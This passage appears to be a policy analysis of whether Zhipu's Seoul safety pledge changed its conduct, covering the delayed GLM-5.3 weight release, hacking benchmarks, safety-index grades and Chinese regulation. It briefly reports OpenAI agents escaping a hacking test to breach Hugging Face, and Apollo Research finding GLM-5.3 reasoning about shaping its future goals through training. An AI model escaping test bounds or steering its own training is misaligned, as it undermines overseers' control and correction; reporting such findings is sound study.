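Zhipu could have used the time to train GLM-5.3 to refuse dangerous requests more often. This would help against careless or unskilled users, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse such training easily. Zhipu could also have improved the screening on its own servers. That protection would last, but it wouldn't cover downloaded copies of the model.

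The delay also gave defenders two more weeks with the model before attackers could run it privately. This helped, but two weeks is short compared with the four to seven months by which open models already trailed. It is also very little time to confirm and repair 2,436 flaws, and many organizations take months to install a fix once it exists.

The tests could have made the biggest difference by leading Zhipu to keep the weights private. Zhipu might have done this if its partners had found something terrible. But before the testing was finished, it had already told the public when to expect the weights, which made it harder to back out.

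Two weeks is also short for a thorough assessment. The American assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days from the model's release. A similar assessment of GLM-5.3, started on launch day, would have finished about a week after the weights were due.

### Why a delay is different from a threshold

Unlike a delay, a threshold determines whether people get the weights at all. If Zhipu had decided in advance not to publish any model that solved more than 100 ExploitGym tasks within two hours, it could have released GLM-5.2, which solved 29. GLM-5.3 solved 105, so Zhipu would have had to keep that model's weights private until the company had protections that still worked after someone tampered with the model. Under a two-week delay, the weights come out at the end of August however many tasks the model solves.

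The limit of 100 is invented, and experts could reasonably argue for a different number or a different test.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, proposes a version of this, with several levels of access between fully closed and fully open. The level would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to partners and paying customers and then to everyone, but it published no test for moving from one stage to the next.

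Without a threshold, outsiders have to guess why Zhipu delayed one model and not another. Its flagship's score on CyberGym rose from 43.2% in February to 77.2% in June, and Zhipu released the weights immediately. The score rose only seven more points by August, but this time Zhipu waited. (Zhipu gave GLM-5 about four hours per task and later models unlimited time, so part of the first increase may come from the extra time.) The company was probably more worried about the jump in exploitation, which would be a sensible reason to wait.

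According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August under the permissive MIT License, while those of GLM-5.3 were still on hold. If Flash is much worse at hacking, Zhipu had no reason to wait. Zhipu could have shown whether Flash also needed to be held back by publishing a limit and Flash's score.

Zhipu improved on this with GLM-5.4 in November. It tied the weights' release to finishing its "safety hardening" instead of announcing a two-week wait, so the work could take as long as necessary. Zhipu still decides for itself when the hardening is finished.

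### Zhipu can't recall the weights

Zhipu's 12-hour emergency rollback works only on its own servers. If the company finds a serious problem in a model people have downloaded, it can publish a safer version and ask users to switch, but those most likely to misuse the model will keep the old one.

The copies also spread quickly. The model page for GLM-5.3 recorded 410,074 downloads in one month. It also lists 37 compressed versions, which run on cheaper hardware, and three that people have trained further. Deleting the original would not remove any of these copies. When Zhipu announced the model, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used it, according to Axios.

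This matters because researchers often learn important things about a model long after its release. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

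The finding came two months after GLM-5.3's launch, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. It isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. If Apollo had found something much worse, though, Zhipu could have fixed its next model but not the copies already downloaded.

### Does openness improve security?

Zhipu argued in its announcement that a world full of open software also needs an "open shield". By this argument, attackers will get powerful tools anyway, so the people who defend hospitals, small companies and volunteer software projects should have them too.

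Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, suffered a breach in the summer of 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test. Axios reported that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because guardrails kept American models from helping. AISI points out that organizations can run an open model without sending private data to its developer.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view three days after the launch, warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman wasn't a neutral observer, because OpenAI competes with Zhipu and had just had the embarrassing accident at Hugging Face. But attackers were already experimenting with open-source AI agents. Axios noted that researchers at the security company Dream had found such agents in an automated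 attack on Taiwan's government that same week, though it didn't say which model they used.

The danger may also be smaller than the benchmark scores suggest. American and British officials tested Kimi K3, a rival Chinese open model, and found that it could not run arbitrary code, the most serious result, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did so in about 20 on average with their safeguards off. This is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the benchmark in Zhipu's tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3.

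The argument for an open shield is weaker for the parts of Zhipu's plan that don't require publishing weights. Zhipu can scan volunteers' code on its own servers and give trusted security teams special access while keeping the weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are best at hacking, so some defenders can use them and the companies can cut off anyone who abuses them.

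Registration can't provide the independence that Tang values in open models. Hugging Face needed help urgently, and the American models refused. An organization in a country that the US or Chinese government dislikes may never get approval.

But attackers get the same independence, and they can use it faster, because a criminal needs only one unfixed flaw while a hospital has to find and repair all of them without shutting down its systems. The imbalance is worst in the first months after a release, when the new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed and few organizations have had time to respond. Zhipu could keep most of the benefits of openness by giving defenders access first and publishing the weights several months later, once they had fixed the most serious flaws.

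## Did the pledge change what Zhipu does?

The pledge may have made Zhipu a little more open with foreign safety researchers. There is much less evidence that it changed how the company builds or releases its models.

The pledge's effect on Zhipu is hard to establish because no one can observe what the company would have done without signing. Researchers can still check whether safety practices appeared when the pledge would have produced them, whether similar companies that didn't sign behaved differently, and whether Zhipu cites the pledge as a reason for its decisions.

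### Timing

Not much happened between May 2024, when Zhipu signed the pledge, and February 2025, when its framework was due. If the pledge changed the company's conduct, the clearest signs should come from that period.

| What Zhipu did | When it became public | Time since signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Included a safety section in a technical report | June 2024 | 1 month |
| Signed the Chinese industry pledge | December 2024 | 7 months |
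| Answered a foreign survey about dangerous abilities | July 2025 | 14 months |
| Described its ethics reviews in detail | April 2026 | 23 months |
| Promised large-scale interpretability research | July 2026 | 26 months |
| Delayed a model's weights for safety reasons | August 2026 | 27 months |
| Published a safety framework | Apparently never | Due after 9 months |

The safety section in Zhipu's June 2024 technical report fits the pledge best, but this is probably a coincidence. The report covered GLM-4, which Zhipu had released that January, and a report that long was probably well under way before the Seoul summit a month earlier. Zhipu also dropped the section from its 2026 GLM-5 report.

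Some of Zhipu's obligations are older than the pledge. Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 cover algorithm filings and security assessments before launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Zhipu would have had to follow these rules even if it hadn't signed the pledge.

Most of the steps that bear on severe risk came in the summer of 2026. That timing can reasonably be defended. Under the Seoul pledge, a developer has to hold back a model only when it is too dangerous, so a company that took the pledge seriously might also have waited until 2026 to delay anything. But this doesn't explain the missing framework, which was due in February 2025 regardless of how capable Zhipu's models were.

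Zhipu's two big releases of mid-2026 also make the pledge look like a weak explanation. The company published GLM-5.2's weights immediately in June but held back GLM-5.3's in August. The pledge was the same in both months, so it can't account for the difference by itself, though it could have made Zhipu more willing to react to whatever did change.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The best available comparison with other companies is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The institute's staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Independent experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each of six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They grade against absolute standards, so all the companies could pass or all could fail.

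Each letter grade converts to a number, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute can't verify what companies report about themselves.

| | Signed in Seoul? | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
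| Zhipu | Yes | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not assessed | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Number of indicators | | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Number of reviewers | | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Zhipu scored higher than the Chinese non-signatories in every edition, though none of its scores is good. A 1.0 is a D.

Zhipu's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 in five months. DeepSeek, which hadn't signed anything in Seoul, rose even more, from 0.37 to 1.02, while Anthropic's score hardly moved. This suggests that much of Zhipu's increase came from a change in how reviewers treated Chinese companies rather than from better safety at Zhipu.

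In the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute called its own method "rather Western-centric" and warned that it might lower the scores of Zhipu and DeepSeek. By the winter edition, the institute reported, reviewers were commending practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as content labeling and incident reporting. The panel had also gained Yi Zeng, the Beijing researcher who had welcomed the Seoul pledge in 2024, and only four people reviewed companies for all three editions.

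The indicators changed too. The information sharing category grew from six indicators to ten, including a new one for the Seoul pledge. The current harms category lost two tests of how well models resist attacks, and gained indicators on military use and safety incidents in 2026.

Survey replies also affect the scores, because they give reviewers evidence that might otherwise be treated as missing. xAI answered both surveys in 2025 but skipped the one in 2026, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. It had other problems that year, so the missing survey explains at most part of the drop.

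It is safer to compare companies within an edition, when they face the same reviewers and indicators.

### Zhipu beside DeepSeek and Alibaba

The summer 2025 edition is particularly useful because signing in Seoul wasn't yet an indicator. Zhipu and DeepSeek got the same letter grade in five of the six domains. Zhipu did better only in information sharing, with a D to DeepSeek's F. One of the six indicators in that domain was whether the company had answered the survey, which Zhipu had done and DeepSeek hadn't.

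This counts in Zhipu's favor. Only three of the seven companies answered the survey that summer (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu), while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't. Zhipu and OpenAI are also the only companies that answered all three surveys from summer 2025 to summer 2026. DeepSeek has answered none, and Alibaba Cloud has answered neither of the two surveys since it joined the index.

But Zhipu received an F in risk assessment, scoring 0.35 out of 4, even though its answers described dangerous-capability tests. Reviewers apparently gave little credit for tests without published results.

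By July 2026, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud were almost impossible to tell apart. Mistral, which also signed the Seoul pledge but published no framework, did worse than both.

| Summer 2026 grades | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed in Seoul? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F |
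| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Credit for the signature alone could explain Zhipu's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, full marks on one of them would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. This is only a rough estimate, since reviewers don't have to weight them equally. But because companies get some credit in the index for signing, their scores can't establish whether signing made them safer.

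Two companies received a D- for safety frameworks even though they have none. The Future of Life Institute says they received small increases for having signed safety commitments and for having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute also gave Zhipu, which had signed the pledge, the same three recommendations, word for word, as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had not. It called on each company to publish a full safety framework, do more safety research of its own instead of waiting for regulators, and establish a whistleblower policy.

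The index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it covers GLM-5 but not GLM-5.2 or the delay of GLM-5.3. A later edition might therefore show a larger gap between Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud.

### A framework without a signature

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has never signed the Seoul pledge, but in 2025 it published its framework of yellow and red lines, along with test results. This is much closer to what Zhipu promised than anything Zhipu has published.

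Zhipu signed the pledge but didn't publish thresholds, while a Chinese laboratory published them without signing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the laboratory is a research institute, and a framework is easier to write when it won't delay a product that customers are waiting for. The Seoul discussions may also have influenced the laboratory, even though it wasn't a party to them. Still, its example shows that thresholds weren't too foreign or politically sensitive for a Chinese organization to publish.

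In August 2026, Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledge, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. This is the one clear case in which it went further than its Chinese competitors, which apparently hadn't held back a model.

The difference might come from the models, though. According to the GLM-5.3 model page, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks within six hours, while Kimi K3, from the non-signatory Moonshot AI, solved 70, so Moonshot may have had less reason to wait. Isolating the pledge's effect would require a non-signatory with a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, and China doesn't seem to have had one in August 2026.

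### Does Zhipu give the pledge as a reason?

Zhipu has cited the pledge to investors as a credential, but it didn't describe any model it had changed, delayed or canceled because of the pledge.

The pledge is missing from the blacklisting statement, the 2026 governance report and the GLM-5.3 model page. The model page has a paragraph on hacking ability but nothing about Seoul, a safety framework or a risk threshold.

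Zhipu said it delayed GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also said on X that it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while still supporting legitimate defensive testing. These statements don't show that the pledge changed what Zhipu does, because a company that hadn't signed one could say the same things.

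This silence is only moderate evidence that the pledge had no effect. Companies don't always name their motives, and a Chinese company might prefer not to say that a promise announced by the British and South Korean governments had delayed its best model. If Zhipu had cited the pledge, that wouldn't prove much either, because a company can easily add a respectable reason to a decision it has already made. A rule that Zhipu had published before testing the model would be much better evidence.

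### What Chinese regulation explains

Chinese regulation explains Zhipu's everyday safety work much better than the Seoul pledge does. The regulations cover security assessments, labels on AI-generated content, records of training data sources and the kinds of requests a model must refuse. A 2025 technical standard sets out how to carry out the security assessments. It is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have followed the binding rules.

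Unlike the Seoul pledge, the rules also carry penalties. According to the Future of Life Institute, authorities can fine a provider up to RMB 50 million or 5% of its turnover, remove its app from stores or suspend its service. For Zhipu, 5% of 2025 revenue would be about RMB 36 million. Suspension would hurt far more, since the company now makes most of its money from cloud services.

The institute concluded that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud operate under the same national rules and received almost identical scores, which fits this conclusion well. But DeepSeek scored much lower under those rules, so regulation can't fully explain the scores.

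Regulation is a weaker explanation for the GLM-5.3 delay. In mid-2026, China had no binding national rule on frontier risks. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply to Zhipu's models because the company is in Beijing.

Zhipu may have been anticipating new rules, as Chinese companies often do. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement among the dangerous abilities of large models. But its section on testing concentrates on cyberattacks, the same risk that made Zhipu delay GLM-5.3. This overlap suggests that Zhipu may have been preparing for the standard, though any company with results like GLM-5.3's would have worried about hacking first.

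### Pressure from Beijing over open models

By July 2026, Zhipu also had reason to fear that the government would restrict open weights. On 8 July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the world's best. Four days later, Popa wrote that Beijing was weighing limits on overseas access.

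A company in that position might delay a model to show that it could police itself. A delay would also fit Tang's interests, because he was arguing publicly for open frontier AI and had a lot to lose from a ban. On the other hand, a two-week delay would do little to satisfy a government worried about foreigners getting powerful Chinese models.

China's proposed export controls may better explain the longer hold on GLM-5.4. The October proposal would prohibit malicious-code generation and restrict vulnerability discovery, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies would have to register certain exports in advance while the final list was pending. Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 in November without releasing its weights. The proposal came too late to have directly caused the August delay, and Zhipu hasn't said that it affected the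 November one.

### Investors, customers and critics

Zhipu probably made some of its disclosures for investors. It mentioned the pledge while preparing to sell shares, and it published its governance report after listing in Hong Kong, where listed companies have to produce one. But investors bought all the new shares Zhipu offered in July 2026 without a safety framework from Zhipu, so they don't seem to have been demanding one.

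Customers got results much faster. In September 2026, after a dispute over how its coding tool ZCode handled users' data, Zhipu apologized, made a series of fixes and published the tool's source code, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026). Zhipu also planned to let customers of its cloud platform choose to have none of their data retained. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) called this option one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese model provider.

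Privacy is a different problem from severe risk, and it isn't clear how many of the complaints came from abroad. But the episode shows that Zhipu can change its conduct and publish sensitive material quickly when it wants to. Developers who distrust ZCode can switch to another tool the same day, but a foreign government disappointed by a missing safety framework has no comparable way to penalize Zhipu.

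Criticism of GLM-5.2 plausibly made Zhipu more cautious with GLM-5.3. CAISI published mixed findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards four weeks before Zhipu announced the delay and new safeguards against malicious requests. The timing fits and the changes address the same kind of weakness, but Zhipu hasn't said it was responding to CAISI. Greg Brockman's warning came three days after the announcement, so it couldn't have caused the delay.

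Zhipu may also have been copying its competitors. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to models that were very good at hacking, and Zhipu's program for selected security partners looks a lot like those restrictions. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. By August, a developer announcing a model with similar hacking skills could expect questions about its precautions.

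Together, the new hacking ability, the criticism and the example of American companies are enough to explain the August delay without the pledge. All three came within a few months, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

### The case that the pledge mattered

The pledge gave outsiders a standard by which to judge Zhipu. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute told Zhipu to "Publish the AI Safety Framework promised at the AI Summit in Seoul". It also told DeepSeek to develop and publish a framework. Zhipu has to explain why it broke its promise, whereas DeepSeek, which made no such promise, can treat the recommendation as advice.

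The pledge may also have brought Zhipu into closer contact with foreign experts. In winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute praised the company for letting outside evaluators publish safety results uncensored and for being willing to defer to external authorities in an emergency. Zhipu had also said it was developing a plan for existential risk. To answer dozens of questions about dangerous abilities, someone at the company has to find out how it handles those abilities, and that person may notice what is missing.

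There is reasonable support for part of the claim that the pledge changed Zhipu's behavior. Zhipu is more open with foreign researchers than DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and the pledge clearly changed what critics could ask of it. But the pledge may not have caused Zhipu to answer a foreign survey, because a company that wants recognition abroad is more likely to do both. Mistral also signed the pledge but didn't answer the survey in 2026.

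The openness also had limited practical effect. Zhipu commissioned no independent tests before releasing its top model in 2026, so outside evaluators had no results from such tests to publish. Its grade for risk assessment rose from F to D+ in winter 2025, then fell back to F.

### The case that it did not

The best evidence that the Seoul pledge had little effect comes from what it added to Zhipu's other obligations. Only the Seoul pledge required thresholds, a published framework and a willingness to hold back unsafe models. Chinese regulation and the Chinese industry pledge already covered most of the rest. If the Seoul pledge had a strong effect, it should show in these three requirements.

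Zhipu has apparently published no risk thresholds or safety framework. It has withheld model weights twice, which is the closest it has come to doing something that only the Seoul pledge required. But it did so without a published threshold, more than two years after signing and just after several other pressures had appeared.

The case that the pledge didn't change Zhipu's behavior is strong for its public conduct, where there was no change to explain, but weaker for what happens inside the company. Zhipu's 2025 survey answers imply that it has an internal limit for unacceptable risk, which the Seoul pledge could have influenced. Zhipu could provide evidence of this by publishing the limit, the date it was adopted and a release decision that depended on it.
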